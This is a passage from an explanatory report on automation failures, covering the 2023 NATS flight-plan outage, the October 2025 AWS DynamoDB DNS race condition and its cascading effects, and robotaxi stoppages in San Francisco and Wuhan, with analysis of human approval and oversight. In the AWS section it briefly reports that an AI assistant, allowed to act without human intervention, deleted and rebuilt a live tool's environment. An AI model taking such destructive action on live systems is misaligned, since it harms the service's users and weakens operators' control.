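Poor communication added to the harm. NATS warned its own control-room supervisors at 09:23, but airlines and airports did not hear about the restrictions until 10:45 or later. One group of regional airports learned about the failure from BBC News. Airlines wanted earlier warnings, even about problems that might soon disappear, while NATS worried that such warnings could themselves cause disruption.

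Airlines had no reliable estimate of when the service would return, so they cancelled flights that might have operated later. At 20:30, more than two hours after the last restriction ended, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

### Did safety require a complete stop?

NATS's strongest defence is that it kept people safe. NATS found no flight safety incidents resulting from the failure, and the CAA panel praised its staff for this. About three-quarters of the day's expected flights still operated. If the system had kept running with a guessed route, it could have given controllers false information without anyone noticing.

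The software could have set the bad plan aside for a person and continued with the others, instead of guessing or stopping altogether. Frequentis Comsoft objected that later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing one plan could corrupt the next. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan or used a similar protection.

Evidence that emerged in June 2024 strengthens the panel's case. A NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 software, which detected that the route made no sense, sent the plan for manual handling and kept running. The supplier had rewritten the software in 2021 to support a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked that check. NATS had not known about the check, so it could not have noticed its removal.

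NATS originally reasoned that nobody could have filed such a plan before, because the system had processed 15 million plans without stopping. But the software in use until 2021 would not have stopped for one, so its clean record is little evidence of how the later version would behave. NATS maintains that the earlier versions never received a plan of this kind.

### Was the fault foreseeable?

The exact failure would have been hard to predict because it required six conditions, including two waypoints with the same name on either side of British airspace and a missing exit point. Tests of the 2021 software with more than 400,000 flight plans, some containing other combinations of duplicate names, did not reveal it.

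Duplicate waypoint names were a well-known problem. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another. NATS had given the supplier a description of the logic that would have prevented the failure, but the supplier missed it when writing the code. NATS did not check the code, and its tests concentrated on whether the finished routes were correct.

The regulator, the CAA, did not catch the omission either. It chose not to audit the software in 2018 or 2021 because it saw little risk to safety. It was right about safety, but it did not consider the effect of losing most of the country's flight-plan capacity.

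NATS could have prepared for the loss of FPRSA-R without foreseeing this particular flight plan. It could have rehearsed a failure of both computers, timed the diagnosis and decided when to call the supplier. A drill might not have revealed the stuck message, but it could have shown that the experts were too far away.

### The price of a larger fallback

NATS estimated that manual entry at 80% of FPRSA-R's capacity would require about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It also expected more errors, which would create a safety risk. The panel accepted that adding this manual capacity was not worthwhile.

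A failure costing £75 million to £100 million once every five years would average £15 million to £20 million a year, so the plan's financial costs and benefits are closer than they look. But one failure is poor evidence of how often to expect another, and the extra staff would help only with this type of outage. The risk of errors is a better reason than cost to reject the plan.

Having the more specialised engineers on site at all times would have required another 102 staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested extra cover in the summer and at other busy times instead. Calling the supplier sooner would have cost far less than either option.

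### What has changed

NATS filtered out similar plans immediately after the failure and installed a permanent fix on the night of 18 September 2023. The software no longer searches for an exit point among waypoints that come before the entry point.

NATS also recommended changes to how it handles incidents. It wanted clear triggers for calling a supplier, one list of supplier contacts, better instructions for the message switch, and a review of whether one person should oversee the response. It rated the lack of an up-to-date map of its connected systems as a minor finding, arguing that keeping one was "effectively impossible". The panel considered the missing map a major finding because the confusion on the day was about how two systems interacted.

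The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. NATS has since revised its command structure, created the post of Traffic Volume Manager and updated its policy on early warnings. The industry held its first joint rehearsal of a major incident in February 2025 and plans to repeat it every year.

By June 2026, all 34 recommendations were complete or part of continuing work, according to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026). The continuing work includes stronger financial incentives for NATS, which, as of December 2025, the CAA had left to a review that will end in 2028. NATS met the recommendation on software diversity, which was to review and explain its policy, not to put different software in the backup.

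Another incident tested the new arrangements on 30 July 2025. The CAA said that NATS's response had prevented disruption on the scale of 2023, but that there was still room for improvement.

NATS plans to replace FPRSA-R and the older flight-data system in 2030, having previously aimed for 2015. The panel warned that the staff who know how to maintain the present systems will have retired by then, so another delay could leave NATS without the people it needs to repair them.

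## Amazon's cloud outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations over the internet. Its outage on 20 October 2025 began with a fault in one automated system. Engineers repaired the fault in less than three hours, but by then other automated systems were failing in turn, and the outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS has 38% of the market for cloud infrastructure, according to Gartner figures in a CBS News report. The outage started in a database service called DynamoDB in northern Virginia, one of AWS's most important regions. Many online services keep customer records and other essential data in DynamoDB, and many of AWS's own services depend on it too.

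### What a DNS record does

Programs refer to an internet service by name but connect to it at a numerical address, which they look up in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). If the directory has no address for DynamoDB, programs cannot reach the database, even though the database and its contents are undamaged.

DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*. These records direct traffic to load balancers, which share incoming requests among servers. They have to change when AWS adds servers, when equipment fails and when too much traffic goes to one place.

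Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described the system in more detail in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, with hundreds of servers behind each one. On a recent Prime Day, Amazon's shops alone sent DynamoDB 151 million requests a second.

Two programs manage the DNS records and have full authority over routine updates. The Planner examines the load balancers and writes a plan listing which to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor then changes the records to match the plan. The Planner therefore acquires information, interprets it and decides, while the Enactor acts. Staff can request a change, such as more capacity, but Howard said that automation now makes most of these requests too.

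AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. They all do the same work and use a lock to take turns. While one Enactor is updating a name, the others wait and try again.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It checks only once, then works through a list of names and may have to wait for the lock at each. The job is normally quick, so the check is still valid at the end. On the night of the outage, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind.

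The example below uses invented plan numbers, as Howard did in his talk.

| Step | What happens | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than plan 109 | 109 |
| 2 | A waits for the lock while the Planner writes plans 111 to 145 | Changes as other Enactors apply newer plans |
| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 145 to every name | 145 |
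| 4 | A finally reaches the main name and applies plan 110, relying on its old check | 110 |
| 5 | B starts its clean-up and deletes plans much older than 145, including 110 | None |

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which actions happen. If B had cleaned up before A reached the main name, plan 110 would already have been deleted when A tried to use it. A's plan would have been too recent for B to delete if A had been only slightly late.

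The designers had good reasons for each part. Without a clean-up, old records would pile up until DynamoDB reached its record limit. The designers had also considered that an Enactor might briefly restore an older plan, but this seemed harmless because the next update would replace it. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

### Why people had to repair the record

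The Planner was still writing good plans that should have quickly restored the main name's address, but the Enactors' attempts to apply them failed. Each update also had to save the current plan, so that staff could return to it if the new one caused trouble. The current plan was gone, so there was nothing valid to save, and the code could not handle that. Because the Enactor made both changes in one transaction, which had to succeed or fail as a whole, the good addresses in the new plan never took effect.

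All three Enactors failed in the same way, as the identical flight-plan computers had in Britain. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, points out that the outage involved five mechanisms meant to improve reliability: the duplicate Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the saved plan.

Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* disputes AWS's description of the race condition as the root cause. By AWS's account, every Enactor would also have stopped if an employee had accidentally deleted the same record. The race would then be only one way of exposing a more basic flaw. AWS has not explained why a missing plan should stop an Enactor from installing a good one. If this criticism is right, the Enactors would need to be able to recover from an empty record, whatever the cause, even if AWS prevented the race.

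### Fourteen hours of failures

The times below are from AWS and Howard. They are in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's main name loses all its addresses |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the problem to DNS |
| 01:15 | Temporary repairs reconnect some internal services and tools |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the DNS records, but new servers still fail to start |
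| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server-management system |
| 05:28 | The server-management system recovers and some new servers start |
| 05:30 | Some load balancers begin to have more connection errors |
| 05:38 | AWS finishes disabling DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide |
| 06:21 | A backlog delays the network settings for new servers |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detects the load balancer problem |
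| 09:36 | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 | New servers get their network settings at normal speed again |
| 13:50 | Server launches return fully to normal |
| 14:09 | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |
| 14:20 | The main outage ends |

Customers' existing servers kept running throughout, but many services need to start new ones to handle more traffic or replace failed machines. AWS can start a customer's server only on a physical machine that has a current "lease" with its server-management system. The system renews each lease by checking on the machine every few minutes, and these checks use DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired.

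When DynamoDB returned, the server-management system tried to renew the leases across the whole region. In what AWS calls "congestive collapse", the queue was so long that requests expired before the system could finish them, and each expired request led to another attempt.

A system can stay busy but stop making progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose it can process 100 requests a minute, each request expires after 10 minutes, and 5,000 machines need a lease at once. In the first 10 minutes it renews 1,000 leases. The other 4,000 requests then expire, and 4,000 replacements join the back of the queue. If the system still has to work through the expired requests, that takes 40 minutes, by which time the replacements have expired too. The backlog formula used for the invoices would not predict this, because it assumes that work gets done at a steady rate however long the queue is.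 If engineers emptied the queue at the start and admitted 1,000 requests at a time, the same system would renew all 5,000 leases in 50 minutes.

AWS's engineers eventually did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this situation, were wary of making it worse, and tried several other measures first. At 04:14, an hour and 49 minutes after the DNS repair at 02:25, they limited new work and began selective restarts, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. If they had known what to do at 02:25, and the work had taken the same time, they would have finished at about 03:39.

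Researchers call a failure that outlasts its trigger a metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study that found at least four such failures among 15 major AWS outages over a decade. DynamoDB had a similar problem in 2015, when repeated requests overloaded one of its internal services. Fortune (2015) reported that engineers had to pause those requests before they could add capacity and restart the service. The exact fault in 2025 was new, but AWS had good reason to rehearse recovering from an overloaded queue.

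### Healthy servers taken out of use

Once the server-management system recovered, another program also had a backlog of network settings to send to the new servers. Load balancers began testing servers whose settings had not arrived. The servers failed the tests, then passed, then failed again, so the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back.

The changing results put more load on the system that ran the health tests, and delays in that system triggered automatic failover. Failover normally protects customers by sending traffic away from a group of data centres that has a problem. Here it took healthy equipment out of service, which left some customers without enough capacity.

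At 09:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which put all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. It also left customers without that protection for about four and a half hours, so a real failure in one group of data centres could have done more damage than usual. The engineers could accept this risk because they knew why the health tests were failing, which the testing system could not work out. They also had permission to switch failover off, and the control for doing so still worked.

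A similar problem affected Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data. When login credentials on some of its machines expired, automation tried to replace the machines, but no replacements could start, so the affected databases were unavailable. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 06:45 but did not restore the last of these databases until 04:05 the next day, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended.

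In both cases, the automation removed equipment with suspected faults as a precaution. Removal is cautious only while enough other equipment remains to do the work.

### Repair tools that needed the broken system

Other AWS teams use DynamoDB to build the kind of lock that the Enactors share. The DynamoDB team built theirs from DNS records instead, so that the Enactors could still work, and help restore DynamoDB, when it was down.

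Howard said staff had practised for situations in which updates could not go through, but their repair tools depended on the Enactor being available. Engineers could have repaired the records without these tools, but they found it faster to get some of the tools working first.

Diagnosis was also hard because the responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. The team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Howard warned against adding another alarm after every incident. The plans also had long strings of characters as names, which suit software but are difficult for tired people to compare at night.

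Legitimate customers could not open or read AWS support cases until 02:40. The Support Center had moved to another region, as its designers intended, but a system that supplied account information gave it invalid responses. The designers had set the Support Center to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were wrong. Until 01:25, many customers also had trouble signing in to the website they use to control their AWS services, so some could not easily start their own recovery plans.

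### Eight days to restore the automation

AWS used the same DNS system in every region. The engineers did not yet fully understand the race condition, but they knew it could happen in any region, so they disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. Until they finished at 05:38, nearly six hours after the failure began, other regions were exposed to the same fault.

Stopping the automation left the existing DNS records in place, and DynamoDB kept working. AWS may not have been able to add capacity in the usual way, but it installs capacity well in advance. This made the stop much safer than the one in Britain's flight-plan system, where the stored data became less useful with each minute.

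The engineers then had to show that their correction worked. Ordinary tests might run a million times without producing the unlucky timing, so the team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check every sequence of events the model allows. Using it, they found that the original design was sound and that later changes to the code had introduced the race. An AI tool, Amazon Q, helped build the model and find differences between it and the code in use. Engineers had to judge which differences mattered, since some were only simplifications in the model.

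The team had a validated fix by 22 October and installed it in the first region by 24 October. By 28 October the fix was in every region and the automation was running again. AWS had restored the automation's authority over routine updates after about eight days.

### The effect on other organisations

Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon Web Services recovering from outage that caused disruptions worldwide* (2025). A year-end count by the technology company Ookla put the number of reports at more than 17 million, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). The number of reports gives only a rough idea of how many people had trouble.

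The outage took down Canvas, an online system that half of North America's college and university students use for course materials and assignments. Ohio State University told its 70,000 students to ask their instructors about alternative plans, and Canvas was still down there in the late afternoon. In Britain, the outage affected the Home Office and the departments responsible for tax, benefits and driving licences, according to the ministerial answer *Amazon Web Services* (Murray, 2025). It also disrupted Lloyds Bank, Computer Weekly reported, although the fault was in the United States.

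Some businesses could not take customers' calls because the outage disrupted Amazon Connect, which AWS sells to companies that run call centres. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in. A company that planned to handle an outage by answering calls could therefore have lost its website and its call centre together.

The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million in direct losses, a figure cited in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Ponce Bank estimated its own loss for the day at $50,000 to $100,000, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025).

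Other organisations had only minor trouble. Starbucks said its app had a brief, limited problem while its stores served customers normally, according to Associated Press' *What to know about the Amazon Web Services outage* (2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though recent changes took longer to reach them. The software company Tonkean stayed online but could not install changes to its own product, it wrote in *The AWS DynamoDB Incident*. It could not have fixed a serious fault of its own that day.

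### Would human approval have helped?

A defender of AWS's automation can argue that no team could maintain these records by hand, so AWS should limit what the automation can remove and rehearse recovery instead of having someone approve each change. The scale supports this argument. If the Planner wrote just one plan a minute in each of Amazon's 39 regions, a single approver would have about a second and a half per plan.

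A larger team with more time would probably have approved the same plans. Plans 110 and 145 were both valid when the Planner wrote them, and deleting old plans was routine. The harm came from the order in which the Enactors applied and deleted the plans, and an approver could not have seen that order in any of them.

People also make changes that remove too much. In 2017 an AWS employee following an established procedure to take a few servers out of use entered part of a command incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*. A limit on removals applies whether a person or a program gives the command.

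The limit has to measure the right thing. A rule against leaving the main name with no address could have prevented both the race and the accidental deletion that Computer Enhance describes. A cap on DNS changes per minute would not have prevented this outage, because deleting one plan removed every address for that name. AWS promised more protection against incorrect plans but gave no details. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover, and restrict new work in one of its server systems based on queue length.

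Such limits can also keep broken servers in use. A service with 60 servers might need 35 to handle its traffic. If faulty health tests reject 30 of them and there is no limit, the remaining 30 are overloaded. If the load balancer may remove no more than 15, the service has 45 and keeps working. But if 20 servers really are broken, the same limit leaves five of them among the 45 in use, and about one connection in nine fails until somebody steps in. The best limit depends on how often the tests are wrong and how quickly a person can respond.

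Engineers spent an hour and 49 minutes finding a way to restart the server-management system, so there is also a strong case for rehearsing recovery. AWS said it would build tests of that recovery. The problem with the DynamoDB team's tools suggests that a rehearsal should also remove whatever the recovery plan relies on. A drill with the Enactor unavailable might have exposed the problem beforehand.

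But the argument from scale does not cover every change. Howard said that most new plans came from added capacity or shifts in traffic, which did not need to happen quickly, and that the race would never have come to light if the system had produced fewer plans. AWS could send routine changes through a process lasting hours, giving a person time to examine unusual ones, and keep a fast process for emergencies. Staff would seldom use the emergency process, though, and it might not work when they needed it. Howard did not say which arrangement was better.

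After a separate outage in December 2025, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The outage affected a tool that helps customers track their AWS spending. Jacobs reported in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that engineers had let an AI assistant make changes without human intervention, and that it had deleted and rebuilt the tool's environment. Amazon introduced the review requirement even though it blamed incorrectly set permissions and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. Decisions about access are much rarer than DNS updates, so a reviewer has time to consider how much damage a person or program could do with that access.

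## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco on one evening in December 2025, and many of Apollo Go's did the same in the Chinese city of Wuhan on another in March 2026. Waymo is a sister company of Google, and Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The software in these cars has full authority over steering, braking and accelerating, yet both stoppages left a lot of work for people, including some who worked for neither company.

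### The people behind a driverless fleet

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation on the road, it can request help from a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. By the company's own figures, 70 assistants supported a fleet that provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Even if all of them worked without a pause, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride, so the cars must do nearly all of the driving alone.

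Other staff do tasks that are part of an ordinary taxi driver's job. A support team calls passengers when a trip is interrupted. An Event Response Team in the United States deals with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, and a telephone line lets police and firefighters reach the company. Roadside crews and tow trucks fetch cars that cannot move, and the cars need depots for parking and charging.

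In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. The table shows some of their answers, taken from his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant, in milliseconds.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | United States | Not given |
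| May Mobility | United States | 100 to 140, or 500 at worst |
| Motional | United States | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | United States | Not given |
| Waymo | Half in the United States, half abroad | 150 from the United States, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

Waymo's overseas assistants, some of them in the Philippines, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla differs in letting its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

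Markey's office treats the delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A quarter-second delay matters much less when a car is stopped and waiting for advice. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer, and it depends on how often cars request help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants help.

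### Advice that a car waits for

Waymo says its assistants only make suggestions, which the car's software can use or reject, so the car keeps its authority over every manoeuvre. But a car that asks for confirmation at an intersection stays where it is until an assistant answers, according to Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The refund software with an approval button likewise can't proceed until a clerk is free.

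The car's ability to reject advice has also failed as a safeguard. According to Markey's office, US accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. A car requests help when its software is uncertain, so the software may also be less able to detect a wrong answer.

Designers can make a vehicle depend less on getting an answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That may be harder on a city street lined with parked cars.

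In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car may not be fully driverless if it waits in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. He suggests that such a car may belong at level 3 of the scale published by the engineering body SAE, rather than level 4. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe condition without a person's help, whereas a level 3 vehicle can call on a person to take over.

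### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

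The times below, most of them approximate, come from Waymo's filing and from text messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. The Chronicle's article also appears in Mass Transit as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
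| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them back |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear |
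| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and for the first five hours they had no notable trouble. Then requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets, because each car still had to drive to a depot or park, often passing through more dark intersections. Britain's flight-plan computers could make a fail-safe stop without physically blocking anything, but a car that stops in an intersection obstructs traffic, sometimes including other robotaxis. The blackout that made it harder for the cars to keep driving had also affected the depots, so it was harder for them to return.

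### How many cars stopped?

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 stalled. But Waymo told the regulator that only 829 of its vehicles spent any time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m.

The larger figure is almost certainly a count of stops. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 in the area, an average of nearly two per car, though some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all.

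Waymo adds that the total includes cars held up by congestion and by other people's driving. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, at least 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no stop long enough to count. But the total counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out the total obstruction.

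More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals, including at least two by emergency workers. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that there were 62 retrievals by roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car. The totals may differ because the two sources counted those two cases differently. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way, so not all of them were blocking traffic.

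Waymo's filing and its testimony at the hearing both attribute the delays to the volume of requests, which makes the cause clearer than some coverage suggests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says instead that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed.

### Why 70 assistants can be plenty one day and too few the next

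An example with invented rates shows how a shared cause changes the demand for help. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks one question every two hours, and that each answer takes an assistant one minute. The fleet then produces

3,000 ÷ 120 = 25 questions a minute,

and 70 assistants can answer 70. If the cars ask independently, the number varies from minute to minute but will usually be between 15 and 35. A minute with more than 70 questions would practically never happen.

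If a blackout causes 800 of the cars to each request help every five minutes, those cars send 160 requests a minute, while the other 2,200 still send about 18. The total of 178 is about two and a half times what the assistants can answer.

The backlog formula used for the invoices would have this queue growing without limit. In fact it levels off, because a car that is waiting does not ask anything else. If the assistants keep up with the rest of the fleet, they have 52 answers a minute left for the blackout area. Each car that gets an answer drives for five minutes before asking again, so

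52 × 5 = 260 cars

are moving at any moment. The other 540 are standing still, and each waits about 10 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

The company could avoid the queue by having 178 assistants on duty, but on most days the extra 108 would have nothing to do. It could also reduce the number of questions. If each of the 800 cars asked one question every 20 minutes, they would produce 40 questions a minute, and the existing team could handle the total of 58 a minute.

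Sharing one team across all cities helps. A separate team for the 800 cars, with the same ratio of assistants to cars, would have only 19 people. But a shared team has spare capacity only while the other cities need little help. A faulty software update that disrupted cars everywhere would cause the same surge in every city at once.

Real queues can be worse than this. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests in the industry and suggests that they could create spiralling delays. He also notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would handle that badly.

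### Work that passed to the emergency services

During the blackout, one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency workers, KQED reported. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

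Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the emergency line. These delays came when the stopped cars made the line most necessary. The mayor got through because he could text the co-chief executive directly. He sent five messages in three hours, and she answered the first ones with a thumbs-up.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that one firefighter had to leave other work to deal with a Waymo that was entering an emergency scene. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said crews can ask the company to move a car remotely, but they cannot always get through, and the remote staff cannot always move the car. The day before the hearing, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, had blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting.

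As far as Waymo knows, emergency workers moved only two cars, so the company handled most of the physical recovery. The larger burden on the city was lost time and attention. A dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes has less time for other calls, and Waymo does not pay for that time. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry. Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on emergency workers.

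Clearing a street blocked by a stopped car requires somebody to notice the car, identify its owner, reach the right person and direct traffic around it, as well as a tow truck. A task analysis that covered only Waymo's employees might include only the tow truck.

### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to assistants. It can now alert the whole fleet to a blackout in a region, so that cars can cross dark intersections there without consulting an assistant. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, which should let staff respond before a queue builds up. The company told the hearing that it had given its emergency-line staff more training, introduced a system for handling the most important problems first and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had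 added or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should have had more freedom from the start, and told the Chronicle that they could have avoided the traffic jams without the extra confirmation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants more human support. In the Cyprus Mail article *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

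The 7,000 crossings give Riggs's argument some support, but Waymo has not published how often an assistant stops a car from making a mistake, and that figure would settle the question. If assistants almost always tell the car to go ahead, the check mainly adds delay. If they prevent one dangerous crossing in every few hundred, removing it could do more harm than the traffic jams did. Cummings's proposal would be useful either way, because cars that send fewer requests about traffic lights will still send them about fallen trees, flooded streets and police officers directing traffic.

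California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator on the emergency line within 30 seconds, starting no later than 1 July 2026. The dispatcher in December had waited 53 minutes. The commission's staff also asked Waymo in 2026 for more information about protecting riders when its operations are disrupted (CPUC, 2026).

The next big test came three days after the deadline, when more than 100,000 people went to see San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed, and that one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. No injuries were reported. The cause this time was heavy traffic rather than dark traffic lights, so better handling of dark signals could not have prevented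 it. As before, though, many cars were stranded in one place by the same cause.

Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that manual overrides, which should let emergency workers take control of a car, had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). He asked for an override that works, more openness around major events and proof that companies can handle large incidents. Some residents wanted the cars off the streets during such events. Smith accepted that as a short-term measure in some situations, but said night workers and hospital staff would still need to travel. The city's buses had also failed to cope with the crowds, and its transport agency apologised.

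### A hundred cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so roughly a tenth of the fleet or more may have stopped.

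Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars. The doors opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into fast traffic and called the police for help. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app still showed the trip as active and that nobody answered Lu's repeated calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, he received an automated message citing a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the onboard emergency system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

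One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then made more than 20 calls to customer service before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), waited 10 minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the car's screen. When that passenger pressed the button, someone answered in under 20 seconds and gave permission to get out.

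A capable assistant might have reassured these passengers, but it could not have made an elevated road safe to walk along. Stopping protects people only if the car stops somewhere they can safely stay or leave. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over instead of stopping in traffic.

### A cause that nobody has published

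The only official explanation is the preliminary one police gave on the night of the stoppage, a suspected system failure. The city's transport bureau said in April that it would publish the results of an investigation. FintecDaily reported that, as of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

Most unofficial accounts blame a loss of communication. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were to minimise risk, but it gives no source. Zhu also considered a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The "network issue" message fits this explanation, but an automated message could be wrong or describe a symptom rather than the cause.

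If the explanation is right, the two cities had different failures. San Francisco's cars could reach the company but had to wait for a person, whereas Wuhan's cars could not reach it at all, so hiring more assistants there would not have helped. A full account would also have to explain why some cars stopped and others apparently did not. The others may have used a different network or server, or may not have been on the road that evening.

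### The halt to new permits

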